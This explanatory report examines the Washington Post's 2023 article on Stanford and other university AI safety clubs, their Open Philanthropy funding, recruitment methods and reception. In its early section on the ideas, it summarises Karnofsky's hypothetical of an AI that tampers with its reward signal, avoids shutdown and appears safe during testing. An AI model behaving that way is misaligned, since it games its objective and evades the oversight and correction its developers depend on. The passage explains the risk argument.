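# The Washington Post's 2023 report on AI safety groups at Stanford and other universities

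## What the Washington Post reported in July 2023 and how it was received

"How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse" is a feature article by the reporter Nitasha Tiku. The Washington Post published it on 5 July 2023, and the Anchorage Daily News reprinted the full text two days later. The article covers student groups at Stanford and other universities whose members fear that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and the wealthy donors who funded many of those groups. The Post's subtitle described them as "a billionaire-backed movement" that was "recruiting college students to fight killer AI".

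The story focuses mostly on two people. Paul Edwards is a Stanford scholar who spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change. Gabriel Mukobi, then 23, had just graduated from Stanford, where he had helped start the student group Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA). Tiku gave less space to Steve Luby, the epidemiologist who teaches with Edwards; Timnit Gebru, former co-lead of Ethical AI at Google; Shazeda Ahmed, a Princeton researcher; and Mike Levine, spokesperson for Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Mukobi is the only student Tiku quoted, so he alone represents organisers on some 20 campuses.

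### The ideas and the months before publication

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and social movement whose followers try to do the most good with the resources they have, often by estimating expected value. In its early years, they urged top graduates to take well-paid jobs and donate the money, for instance to buy mosquito nets for countries with malaria. Many later turned to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. This shift rests on an expected-value calculation, which multiplies what is at stake by the chance of affecting it. If the stake includes every future generation, a tiny cut in the chance of extinction can outweigh a large and certain benefit to people alive today. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, then president of Stanford's EA club, described the concern with extinction as a natural extension of EA thinking in The Stanford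 Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Tiku attributed it to "extreme practitioners" who put people of the far future ahead of present-day suffering. The word "extreme" is inaccurate if it means fringe. Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, traced its rise through books by the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. MacAskill's book was a bestseller, The New Yorker profiled him, and he appeared on The Daily Show.

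Effective Altruism Concepts' *Existential risks from artificial intelligence* makes explicit that the fear about AI does not require a machine that is conscious or hates people. Tiku used the stock example of a system that kills everyone while pursuing a goal as dull as making paper clips. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, had given a more technical version in 2016 in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He explained that a reinforcement learning system learns whatever behaviour maximises a numerical reward. If the system can only press the buttons of an Atari game and the reward is the score, it learns to play well. A far more capable system with access to the real world could instead tamper with its own reward sensor so that it always reports the maximum, then avoid shutdown or repair for as long as possible. Formally, that would be a correct solution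 to the problem its programmers set. Because the tampering requires both sophistication and real-world access, the system could look safe throughout testing. Karnofsky did not think such accidents likely overall, and he thought the risks did not apply to the AI of 2016, but he was concerned because the stakes were so large.

In this report, AI safety means work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. AI alignment is the part of that work aimed at making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Tiku described alignment more loosely, as embedding human ethics into AI systems. AI ethics researchers work on harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and the use of artists' work without paying them.

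Tiku's article followed eight eventful months for EA and AI. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, destroying the fortune of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of EA's largest donors. His Future Fund had backed EA and longtermist projects that year, as Ahmed and colleagues recount in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), and it dissolved after the bankruptcy. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, signed by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, asking AI developers to pause. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* treats the letter as the start of a wave of such calls. In May Geoffrey Hinton, another deep learning pioneer, left Google to warn about AI.

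Other journalists had already covered some of this subject. *Silicon Valley's OBSESSION with the AI APOCALYPSE* (Huet, 2023), published in Bloomberg Businessweek in March, described the same community and had a title very close to the Post's. Tiku added reporting on the campus clubs and their funding.

### The story in Tiku's order

Tiku began with a freshman course on preventing human extinction. Edwards, who considers himself "an apocalypse guy", helped design it in 2018. He and Luby covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about AI's use in surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some cared more about an AI that could match human intelligence and destroy mankind.

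The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reported in 2020 that about 100 students were taking the course and that Luby and Edwards had just launched the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with Open Philanthropy paying for student summer projects. The newspaper also reported that applicants proposed work on nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. So the students whose interest in AI surprised Edwards were probably a minority at that stage.

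Tiku then turned from the classroom to the donors: Elon Musk, Bankman-Fried, the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and Open Philanthropy. She wrote that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a talent pipeline, a figure its staff soon qualified. After a short exchange between critics and Levine, she reported that AI safety groups had appeared at about 20 universities in the United States and Europe within a year and a half, among them Harvard, MIT, Columbia, Georgia Tech and New York University. Earlier in the article, she had written that Open Philanthropy had supported "dozens" of clubs around the country in the past year. The two counts are hard to reconcile, and she gave a source for neither.

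The middle of the article covers Mukobi's path into AI safety. During a gap year in the pandemic, he cared about animal welfare and meat alternatives and found it hard to believe that AI could eradicate humanity. He joined Stanford's EA club, and by 2022 AI was progressing so fast that he thought the warnings looked prescient. That summer he announced SAIA in a blog post, *The Tree of Life*, with a plan for recruiting students. In September he advertised a for-credit seminar by email, offering free boba tea to anyone who came to the introduction. Tiku also described EA's recent scandals, Bankman-Fried's fall and an old racist email by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as the reading groups, free books, travel and co-working spaces that bind the community. Its members also trade estimates of "P(doom)", a personal guess at the probability that advanced AI will end badly.

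The article's ending is warmer. About 100 students had completed SAIA's discussion courses. Luby had reordered his AI lessons to emphasize imminent risks, and he said that nobody needs to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be worried. Edwards still ranked climate change above rogue AI, but ChatGPT had convinced him that AI safety deserved some attention. Stanford's computer science department was planning a regular class on alignment, led by a postdoctoral fellow.

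Mukobi thought AI risk could be a dinner-table topic by the end of 2023. It became one later. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned in a post that Anthropic and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 100 million views.

### Four charges, and who makes them

The narrative contains four accusations:

- Rich donors bought a movement, using grants, prizes and fellowships to make a marginal fear mainstream.
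- Recruiters played down where the movement came from when they approached students.
- Its ideas spread through online forums and reading groups without proper vetting by experts.
- It drew attention and remedies away from harms that AI already causes.

Tiku made the accusation about donors in her own voice, writing that they had "worked to push doomsayers from the tech industry's margins into the mainstream". She also made the accusation about recruiters herself, but mostly implied it by reporting that Mukobi's email left out EA and longtermism directly after the passage on Bankman-Fried and Bostrom. For the accusation about the lack of vetting, she relied on Edwards and on unnamed critics who found the movement unscientific and closer to religion than research. Gebru and other AI ethicists made the accusation about present harms, and Tiku included Levine's reply that both sorts of harm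 have the same root.

Tiku wrote in her own voice that Open Philanthropy set out to build a pipeline of young people who would enter top companies and "agitate for change from the inside". This goes further than the closest document, Karnofsky's 2016 plans. He listed "pipeline building" there, but he meant fellowships and similar programmes to produce people expert in both machine learning and its risks, and he did not mention agitation. The closest match to influence from the inside is a $30 million grant to OpenAI that Open Philanthropy (2017) announced a year later, under which Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board to help oversee its safety work. That influence came through a director and did not involve students. Tiku may have had other sources.

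### The argument over tone on the EA Forum

*Washington Post article about EA university groups* (Lizka, 2023) appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the day the Post published its article. It contained a link, a summary and a reminder to stay civil. The thread drew five comments in two days, so it is weak evidence of what EA's followers thought.

Nathan Young had some nitpicks but found the article "within tolerance", not egregiously unfair, and "pretty supportive" in tone. Aaron Gertler of Open Philanthropy corrected the impression left by several figures and thanked Tiku for the chance to engage on a number of points beforehand. James Herbert pasted in a ChatGPT analysis that rated the article sceptical of EA and mixed on AI safety. That analysis is worthless as evidence because it quotes two phrases, "legitimate field" and "extremely improbable scenario", that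 do not appear in the reprinted text.

Jeff Kaufman disagreed with Young. He knew the subject well from his own project on superintelligence, for which he had interviewed the researcher Dario Amodei (*Conversation with Dario Amodei*, 2017). Kaufman thought Tiku had tried to present the facts accurately, in a tone about 40% of the way from unsupportive to supportive, but he suspected that the main aim was controversy. He supported this view with a list of loaded phrases, all of which appear in the article, though some support his case better than others.

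His best example, "dorm-room musings accepted at face value in the forums", is Tiku's wording, not a quotation from Edwards. It also conflicts with what Edwards told her a few lines earlier, that the forums work like a form of peer review in which authors revise their texts after comments. Tiku's description of Silicon Valley as "enthralled" is also her own colouring.

"Theoretical" is easier to defend, since Levine himself said that others had seen these risks as speculative. Kaufman also objected to the description of students prioritising rogue AI "over other threats", because it implies that work on one threat takes away from work on others. The wording is accurate at least for the funder, since Karnofsky announced in 2016 that AI risk would get a larger "bet" of senior staff time than any other cause. Kaufman's complaint about "purely hypothetical" is weaker still. He replied that Edwards's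 autonomous weapons were hypothetical too, but Edwards had also named surveillance and misinformation, which already existed in 2023.

On Karnofsky, Kaufman was right about the dates but less right about the substance. Tiku introduced the 2016 post by noting that Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law had co-founded Anthropic. The company dates from 2021, so nobody could have had a stake in it when Karnofsky wrote. But his personal ties to its founders were older than the company. Coefficient Giving's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a companion post Karnofsky wrote in May 2016, named Dario Amodei as a close friend and technical adviser. By March 2017 Open Philanthropy was disclosing that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Amodei, then at OpenAI, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic himself, as 80,000 Hours'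 *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* notes. Readers in 2023 had good reason to want to know about the connection, but Tiku was mistaken to present the 2016 post in terms of family ties to Anthropic that came later.

Kaufman also thought the Bostrom email had little to do with the story. In the mid-1990s Bostrom had written to a mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear the claim. Vice's *Prominent AI Philosopher and Father of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email* quoted the message in January 2023. The email did have a small link to Stanford, because SAIA had been giving students copies of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a standard book in EA circles, and stopped after reading it. Mukobi, who identifies as biracial, called the message "sus" but saw it as Bostrom's failure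 and not the movement's.

Tiku's statement that Bostrom "apologized for the slur but little else" is a worse problem than relevance, because Bostrom wrote in *Apology for an Old Email* that he completely repudiated the message and that it did not represent his views "then or now". He did decline to say whether genes contribute to differences in cognitive ability between groups, which is probably what Tiku had in mind. People inside EA were also unhappy with the apology. Habiba Banu, in *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's Apology for an Old Email*, wrote that it was defensive and did not take enough responsibility. In August 2023, after Tiku's article, Oxford University told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and found the apology sincere.

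The last dispute concerned the headline. Lizka had added a footnote saying that journalists don't generally choose their own headlines. Linch Zhang agreed but called the point a distraction, because people who complain about a bad headline don't care who at the newspaper wrote it. This headline deserved some complaint, because Tiku's article didn't show a university "fixated" on the apocalypse. She described a few student clubs, one sceptical professor, one persuaded professor and one planned class, and she reported Mukobi's view that Stanford lagged behind Berkeley.

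### Reactions elsewhere

Outside the Forum, published responses are hard to find. The Stanford Daily, which had covered SERI's launch, appears to have run nothing about the article, and no AI ethics researcher seems to have answered it at length. Gebru had made the case against EA's influence on AI research seven months earlier in Wired's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'* (2022). Ahmed was studying the culture of AI safety when Tiku quoted her, and the paper she later published with colleagues is research on that community, not a reply to the Post.

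Student journalists kept returning to the subject. Scott and Wall-Feng's *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* examined the movement at Harvard, their own campus, a few months before Tiku's report. In April 2026, the University of Pennsylvania's 34th Street Magazine ran *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time*, a feature on why students in EA want to rescue humanity from AI. It opens at the first meeting of a revived EA club, where students chat about their career plans.

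## How much money went to student groups

The Anchorage Daily News reprint of Tiku's article gives five main sums of money. Aaron Gertler responded to three of them on the EA Forum on behalf of Open Philanthropy, and the funder's grant and programme pages can be used to check both accounts. Most of the sums were right or close, and the problems are mainly with what Tiku said they represented.

| Figure in the article | What the reply and records show | Judgement |
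| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearly $500 million for a talent pipeline | Roughly all AI-related spending over eight years | Right sum, wrong label |
| Up to $80,000 a year for an undergraduate leader | Top of a full-time scale starting at $45,000 | Right, but a maximum |
| $14,500 for health insurance | $14,050, for full-time US fellows only | Slightly wrong |
| Up to $100,000 a year for group expenses | Commonly $2,000 to $40,000 | Unconfirmed maximum, far from typical |
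| More than $1.5 million for SERI | $1.75 million by January 2021 | Right |

The surviving copies of the programme pages may be later than the versions Tiku read, so a mismatch with them doesn't prove an error.

### The half billion

Tiku's "pipeline" included think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes and research funding as well as the student fellowship. Gertler accepted the number but described it as Open Philanthropy's total AI spending over eight years, if one counts its work on EA and existential risk as partly about AI. Gertler wrote that under 5% of it went to student-oriented activities such as groups and courses.

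Five percent of $500 million is $25 million, so Open Philanthropy spent less on students in those eight years than the $30 million it granted to OpenAI in 2017. The OpenAI grant is presumably part of the $500 million, though few people would call it spending on a talent pipeline.

Gertler gave no breakdown, but published grants allow a rough estimate of the student groups' share. Open Philanthropy reported $5,873,322 in grants to members of its University Organizer Fellowship between 2022 and April 2024, about 1.2% of $500 million. The periods differ, since the organizer total runs nine months past Tiku's article and the $500 million goes back to about 2015. The organizer total also includes EA and rationality groups, so AI safety clubs received less than $5.9 million.

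Other student money sits outside that total:

- $250,000 for Kuhan Jeyapragasan, the former president of Stanford's EA club, to visit EA groups around the United States, cover their expenses and pay their organizers (Open Philanthropy's *Kuhan Jeyapragasan University Group Organizing*).
- $1,889,027 over two years for early-career fellows, only some of whom worked with students (Open Philanthropy's *Century Fellowship 2022 Cohort*).
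- $285,000 for a summer research programme in Chicago (Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program*).
- $822,620 for a similar programme in Cambridge, England (Good Ventures' *Existential Risk Alliance — Cambridge Fellowship (2023)*).

The $1.75 million for SERI brings the total to about $10.9 million, or 2.2% of the half billion. This leaves out earlier rounds of the Chicago and Cambridge programmes and whatever the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), another Open Philanthropy grantee, spent on student groups. But Gertler would be wrong only if the true figure were more than twice as large.

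The SERI figure is accurate. Open Philanthropy gave Stanford $250,000 in December 2019 for Luby and Edwards's work and added $1.5 million over two years in January 2021. Tiku wrote that the money was "to launch" the initiative, which is imprecise because SERI already existed when the larger grant arrived. The stated purpose was to educate students about global catastrophic risks, not only AI, through fellowships, research, career development, speakers and faculty support. Open Philanthropy later gave another $630,000, bringing the total to $2.38 million.

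### What a student organizer could earn

An early version of Open Philanthropy's fellowship page listed pay of $45,000 to $80,000 a year for full-time undergraduate organizers in the United States, prorated for part-time work. Gertler explained that a student would have to take a gap year, organize full-time and live in an expensive city to reach the top of that range, which hardly anyone did. According to a later version of the page, most grants went to people, largely students, working 15 hours a week or less.

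A student organizing ten hours a week, a quarter of a 40-hour job, would earn $11,250 to $20,000 over a full year, or about $6,500 to $11,500 if they worked only during 30 weeks of term. The older annual scale works out to about $22 to $38 an hour. On the later page, part-time undergraduates typically received $21 to $27 an hour, so either the top rate fell by about 30% or few part-timers had ever received it.

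Tiku's $80,000 figure was therefore accurate as a maximum but misleading about what a student earned. Even lower pay could still surprise readers, as she intended, because most student clubs run on volunteers. Open Philanthropy later conceded that other fields rarely pay undergraduates for part-time organizing.

The health insurance figure of $14,500 looks like a typo for $14,050. The stipend consisted of $10,000 for insurance and $4,050 to cover the tax on it. It went only to full-time fellows in the United States, which ruled out nearly every enrolled student.

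The $100,000 for group expenses is the hardest figure to trace. Gertler didn't deny it, and wrote only that nearly all groups had much lower budgets. Both versions of the fellowship page give $2,000 to $40,000 as a common range, which fits Tiku's earlier phrase, "tens of thousands of dollars in expenses". One possible source is Open Philanthropy's Century Fellowship, a separate and more selective two-year programme that automatically offered $100,000 a year for group expenses to fellows who supported student groups. If Tiku took the figure from there, she credited undergraduates with a benefit from a programme that generally excluded them. An older version of the organizer page could equally have had a higher limit.

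Gertler gave one American group's budget as typical: about $2,800 for food, $1,500 for books and other reading, $200 for digital services and $3,000 for an annual retreat. The total, $7,500, is less than a tenth of the Post's maximum, but it includes no pay. Two organizers each working ten hours a week would cost $22,500 to $40,000 a year on the original pay scale, three to five times the whole budget. Gertler's example is a fair correction to the expenses figure, but it makes a group with paid organizers look much cheaper than it was.

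### A small share of a large budget

A share under 5% was trivial for Open Philanthropy, but it is a poor measure of how much the money mattered on campus. That depends on how the money compared with the other resources available to a student club.

The sums were large by that measure. The organizer grants reached a little over 100 places and averaged roughly $50,000 per place over about two years. Amounts varied widely between places, but the published list doesn't give them. The list includes Stanford, Harvard, Columbia and Georgia Tech but not MIT, and New York University appears only through its Abu Dhabi campus. This is consistent with Tiku's wording that "many" of the new clubs, not all, had leaders on the fellowship.

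The clubs were also very new. When Open Philanthropy started the programme in 2022, its staff knew of relatively few student groups devoted to AI safety or similar subjects outside the EA format. A funder that arrives this early and pays for organizers as well as food can easily become the main supporter of such groups with 1% or 2% of its AI budget. Open Philanthropy was probably in that position by 2023, but this is an inference, because the clubs' income from universities and other donors is unknown.

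The 2026 *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates that the same funder gave about $400 million to AI safety in 2025, roughly 70% of the total for all the funders listed.

### Why Open Philanthropy paid organizers

Asya Bergal and Claire Zabel, who ran the programme, explained it on the EA Forum in August 2022. By then they had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers they had evaluated directly. Bergal looked above all for people who were open-minded and understood their subject. She worried more about ambitious organizers with a weak grasp of the ideas than about unambitious ones, because the ambitious ones could misrepresent those ideas to a larger audience.

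Zabel argued for good pay because organizers, often very young, had to lead discussions on difficult topics, mentor their peers and run large events without a full-time manager. Zabel had also heard many anecdotes of promising people put off by low offers. If raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour made a group five percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of median, Zabel was "pretty confident" that the raise would be worth the money. For someone working ten hours a week over 30 weeks, the raise costs $4,500. Dividing that by 0.05 gives $90,000, so the raise is worthwhile only if the funder values the difference between a median group and a very strong one at that much or more.

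That high valuation was based on a survey in which respondents credited EA groups with 6–7% of the total influence that EA and related sources had had on their careers. Student groups received two thirds to three quarters of that credit, or about 4–5% of the total.

These numbers probably come from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran in late 2020. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) reported that university groups received 64% of the credit given to all groups, or 76% after Open Philanthropy weighted respondents by its own estimate of how valuable their careers would be. The groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard alone received 44%, or 53% with the weights.

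These answers cannot show what effect the groups had, let alone the effect of paying their organizers. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people to take the survey, mostly people its staff and advisers knew and thought promising, and 217 replied. Rose acknowledged in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the result was "primarily data about success stories". The survey did not invite students whom a club had put off for good. Those who did respond may have credited the club where they first discussed the field, even if they would have gone into it anyway.

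Keen students may also have made the groups strong, rather than the other way round, since a fair number of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Most of the influences dated from about 2015 to 2018, years before the fellowship existed. A better test would compare campuses whose organizers narrowly won funding with those whose organizers narrowly missed it.

Zabel acknowledged that generous pay could attract people who only pretended to share the funder's goals. Being motivated by money was acceptable in theory, because Open Philanthropy was paying for work. But an organizer's results are hard to measure, and the team had little capacity to check them, so it preferred people who believed in the cause. Zabel also expected that the spending might look frivolous to outsiders, but thought it better to explain unusual choices than to avoid them for fear of disapproval. Eleven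 months later, the Post reported the $80,000 figure without this explanation.

### From undergraduate stipends to Kairos

In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) announced that the programme would take no new applications for undergraduate stipends after 31 December 2024. Organizers had reported in surveys that the money made them work longer hours and feel more motivated and effective, an effect Rose called substantive but not enormous. Some could not have organized at all without it. But they reported that other students often took a mildly to moderately negative view of the stipends, and some were reluctant to mention them. Rose did not want organizers who already had to defend unusual ideas to have to defend their pay as well. The announcement didn't mention the Post's article.

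Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist organisation Lightcone, criticised the decision. He thought it was a mistake to make less cost-effective grants in order to look frugal, and predicted that doing so would lose more respect than it preserved. A commenter, David T, replied that a group trying to attract people to altruism may make itself less appealing by paying its leaders. Another, Jason, pointed out that unpaid organising favours students with family money, and proposed stipends based on financial need. His objection seems the most practical, since need-based stipends would have kept the money where it made the most difference. In January 2025, Rose restored one exception, for graduate students.

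EA groups moved to CEA under the same announcement, while AI safety groups stayed with Open Philanthropy for a few more months. The programme closed entirely on 22 July 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *University Group Funding*. Open Philanthropy handed most AI safety groups to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, because it expected Kairos to give organizers more active support. It had already granted Kairos $886,285 in October 2024 to provide such groups with advising, workshops and mentorship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project — AI Safety University Group Support*.

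Kairos replaced the old programme with the Pathfinder Fellowship. Each group starts with $500, and its organizers then draft a longer-term budget with a mentor. Selected graduate organizers may receive a stipend. Most groups get a card with a spending cap instead of a payment into an organizer's bank account. The $500 is only a first instalment, so it isn't directly comparable with the Post's $100,000 figure, and Kairos promised to fund groups at levels similar to before.

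The terms were much the same in 2026. For the spring semester, Kairos' *Apply for a Pathfinder Support Grant* asked experienced organizers to upload a budget and state how many graduate students were working on the group at least 15 hours a week. *Pathfinder Fellowship 2026 for Students* (Ogar, 2026) summarised a call for applicants that July, which again offered to cover group expenses for everyone but gave stipends only to graduate students.

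Funding connected to the clubs has grown substantially. Kairos (2026) announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years, and reported that Pathfinder had grown from 15 organizers a semester to more than 100. The grant averages $25 million a year, which equals the maximum for all student activities over eight years under Gertler's 5% figure. This comparison overstates the clubs' funding, because the grant also pays for a large research mentoring programme, workshops and an incubator for new organizations. Part of the grant will go to a new team that starts and supports groups at top universities, but Kairos published no separate figure for student groups. Undergraduates who run those groups still get no stipend, while Kairos advertised senior staff posts at $140,000 to $195,000 a year, and up to $270,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area.

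## How the Stanford group recruited students and dealt with faculty

Stanford AI Alignment (SAIA) began as an offshoot of the campus EA club. *The Tree of Life*, the plan Mukobi published in summer 2022, describes how Stanford EA had spent a year moving towards AI, with speakers at its Monday dinners, retreats and a reading group. Emails advertising an AI speaker brought in students the organizers had never met, including some who had decided against applying for the club's introductory EA course. Committed members became convinced that AI was the most pressing problem but didn't feel they had the skills or openings to work on it. Other members complained that the club seemed to be only about AI. That spring the organizers decided to move most of the AI activities into a separate group.

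### The plan

Mukobi drew the plan as a tree, with the student body as the soil, and borrowed much of it from organizers at Georgia Tech and Harvard. SAIA would email school-wide lists and student societies, ask professors for a few minutes at the start of a class, and offer free food and books at an hour-long introduction. Mukobi wanted to hold the introduction early in the term, before students' schedules filled up. Students would hear a short talk, discuss it, learn what kinds of people the field needed, and sign up for more.

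Recruitment started with a reading group, which also tested whether students suited the field. Most would follow AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that groups on several campuses already used. Mukobi expected many students to discover that they didn't want to work on AI safety, and he didn't mind losing them. But he wanted to keep promising students who were just busy or bored, so he planned reminders, snacks and a shared spreadsheet where everyone could see who had posted a question about the reading.

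Students who finished, stayed interested and seemed promising to the organizers would become core members, the trunk of the tree. SAIA would then try to keep as many of them as possible, offering one-to-one advice, retreats and weekly work sessions where they told the group their goals, all aimed at a job in AI alignment. The branches were alumni and other professionals, who would mentor students and tell them about job openings.

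Mukobi listed seven assumptions:

- The field is short of talented people.
- Universities have many students who would suit it.
- Many of those students aren't working on alignment simply because they haven't come across it.
- EA groups are not the best way to reach them.
- Others care about the problem but lack skills, confidence or a mentor.
- One-to-one meetings help students advance their careers.
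- People get more done when they announce their goals to their peers.

The plan depends most on the assumption that telling more students about alignment produces more researchers. If the most suitable students would find the field anyway, SAIA would mainly be helping people who were already going to enter it.

For the same reason, Mukobi proposed to measure success by the number of students whom SAIA "counterfactually" steered into alignment careers, meaning students who would otherwise have done something else. He would weigh that number against the students' skill, the group's sense of community and its reputation on campus. This is the right measure but very hard to apply because nobody can observe the career a student would otherwise have had. SAIA does not appear to have published a count.

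He also estimated that in ten hours a week, one organizer could lead two reading groups of eight students (four hours), hold five half-hour individual meetings (two and a half hours) and run an event (three and a half hours). Four organizers could therefore support 64 readers and 20 core members. This schedule leaves no time for publicity or booking rooms, though Mukobi thought most of the critical work would come before term and that EA groups or hired staff could do some of the rest.

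The actual numbers were probably close to this. According to the Anchorage Daily News reprint, the group had begun its second round of discussions by March 2023. Two full rounds at Mukobi's capacity would have had 128 places, not far above the 100 students who had finished by the time of the article.

### The shortened quotation about professors

Tiku's most damaging evidence about faculty comes from the same plan. She wrote that, to guard against "reputational hazards", Mukobi had promised to "prioritize students and avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Her quotation omits the rest of the sentence, in which Mukobi made an exception for asking to speak briefly at the start of a class. He also limited the policy to the time before SAIA had "a more solid reputation", and perhaps until the gap had narrowed between people working on alignment and people working to make AI more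 capable. By "unaligned" he seems to have meant professors who didn't think alignment was worth working on.

Tiku's cut made a temporary policy towards sceptics look permanent. Other parts of the plan also suggest that Mukobi wasn't trying to avoid faculty. He hoped to bring SAIA under SERI or the Stanford Center for AI Safety, both run by professors. He planned to judge the group's success partly by what AI professors thought of it, and he wanted members to publish at mainstream machine learning conferences.

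The full sentence only partly answers the criticism. SAIA would decide for itself when its reputation was solid enough, and the gap between the two research communities might never narrow. In the meantime, it would recruit students and put off talking to the people on campus best placed to explain why it might be wrong. Most student clubs have no duty to seek out their critics, but SAIA ran a for-credit seminar on a contested subject and would have benefited from hearing from them.

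Georgia Tech's group later found professors more receptive than this caution implies. Yixiong and Parv recalled in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* that no professors at Georgia Tech had been actively interested in AI safety. The following year, the organizers met about eight new professors one-to-one. More than six faculty members then agreed verbally to contribute to a research centre, and the dean of computing gave a go-ahead, according to the group's *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative Retrospective 2025-2026*. AI safety was a more respectable subject by then, so Mukobi might have had a cooler reception in 2022.

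It is also unclear whether SAIA ever followed the policy. On 15 June 2023, three weeks before Tiku's article, Mukobi wrote in a note he added to the plan that the group had finished a successful first year but had "diverged significantly" from some of what he had written. He didn't specify which parts. Tiku quoted the plan without mentioning the note.

### Whether students should have heard about EA

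The accusation that SAIA concealed its origins depends on three premises: the group grew out of Stanford EA, its invitations didn't say so, and students needed to know about the connection.

Nobody disputes SAIA's origins, which Mukobi explained in a public post. He also wrote there that he planned to direct interested graduates of the EA course to the new group. Nor has anyone challenged Tiku's report that Mukobi's September 2022 email mentioned neither EA nor longtermism. The omission was probably deliberate, since Mukobi had written that the new group could reach students "without the direct EA association", a phrase that supports the accusation better than anything Tiku quoted.

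But he sent the email two months before the FTX scandal and four months before the Bostrom scandal, so neither scandal can be the reason he left EA out.

Mukobi's stated reason was that people can work on AI alignment without an EA mindset, and that some who would be good at it find EA off-putting. Bergal and Zabel made the argument more fully when they explained Open Philanthropy's fellowship. Zabel pointed out that most people in the field had arrived through EA philosophy and so found that route natural. Zabel argued that someone who first saw the evidence about AI without that philosophy would be unlikely to choose it as the best way to recruit others, because most people already think human extinction would be terrible, "no fancy philosophy needed". Zabel also thought that good pay for organizers would look less odd in a group associated with the tech industry than in a movement known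 for cost-effectiveness.

These are good reasons to have a separate group, but its members may still have had reason to want to know where it came from. How much they needed to know depends on what they were deciding. Someone deciding whether to attend a half-hour talk with free tea mostly needs to know the subject, and Mukobi's email was blunt about that, warning of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment".

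Some other groups were less open about their subject. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a guide to the opinions of organizers at 13 groups, describes one organizer who at first didn't emphasize catastrophic risks and let participants discover them gradually through the course materials. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research found the subject much bigger than she had expected. Playing down the risks at first seems worse than leaving out EA, because the risks are what the course is about.

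A student joining a term-long seminar could fairly expect more information than Mukobi's email gave. The organizers should explain who pays for the group, where the curriculum comes from and that they hope to steer participants into particular careers. They should also say that they are judging who is promising, because a student may otherwise mistake an assessment for a friendly chat. They should mention the link to EA too, but it matters less than the recruiting. They could cover all of this in a few sentences at the first session. SAIA may have done so, since Tiku reported only on the emails.

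A former student organizer made a related criticism from inside EA, arguing that EA groups urge members to work out for themselves which cause matters most, but that few do. Nearly all the committed members this organizer knew had settled on AI safety unless they already had a background in animal welfare or biology. At retreats, newcomers heard confident claims they had no time to check and won approval by agreeing. The organizer acknowledged that this account might overstate the influence of discussion leaders, since the people who stay tend to have started with similar views.

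SAIA partly avoids this problem because its name makes clear that it has already chosen a cause. But a student who joined without going through EA might never compare AI as a cause with malaria or pandemics.

### CS120, the "regular Stanford class"

Edwards promised that neither students nor outside experts would teach the planned alignment class, which was almost certainly CS120, "Introduction to AI Safety". Max Lamparth created it after finishing a doctorate in Munich in August 2023. It is in most respects an ordinary course, with weekly quizzes and a final project worth a third of the grade. The computer science department lists it jointly with Science, Technology and Society.

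The regular class is less separate from the people in Tiku's article than the ending suggests. Stanford University's page *Max Lamparth* describes him as a postdoctoral fellow at three institutions, one of them SERI, with Luby, Edwards and the computer scientist Clark Barrett as advisers. In *Fellowship Spotlight*, an interview with Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), Lamparth credited all three advisers with making the course possible. So the class came partly out of the same Open Philanthropy-funded initiative that sponsored the student group.

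The EA club may have helped start SERI. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* credits Kuhan Jeyapragasan and other members with founding it, while Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* traces it to the course that Luby and Edwards taught. Both accounts could be true if students pressed for an initiative that the professors then led.

CS120 looks more like mainstream computer science than Mukobi's emails did. The autumn 2025 schedule covers human preferences, training data, adversarial attacks and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models (Stanford University, 2025). One lecture is titled "Needs for AI Safety Today: Beyond the Hype", and another deals with supervising advanced AI. Outside experts appeared as guests, including staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Deb Raji of Berkeley, who is known for work on algorithmic bias. The previous year's course included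 guest lectures on AI ethics and AI governance (Stanford University, 2024).

The syllabus includes the kind of disclosure that SAIA's email lacked. It warns students that white men in rich countries have written much of the work on existential risk, and especially on longtermism, and asks them to consider how authors' social positions shape their views.

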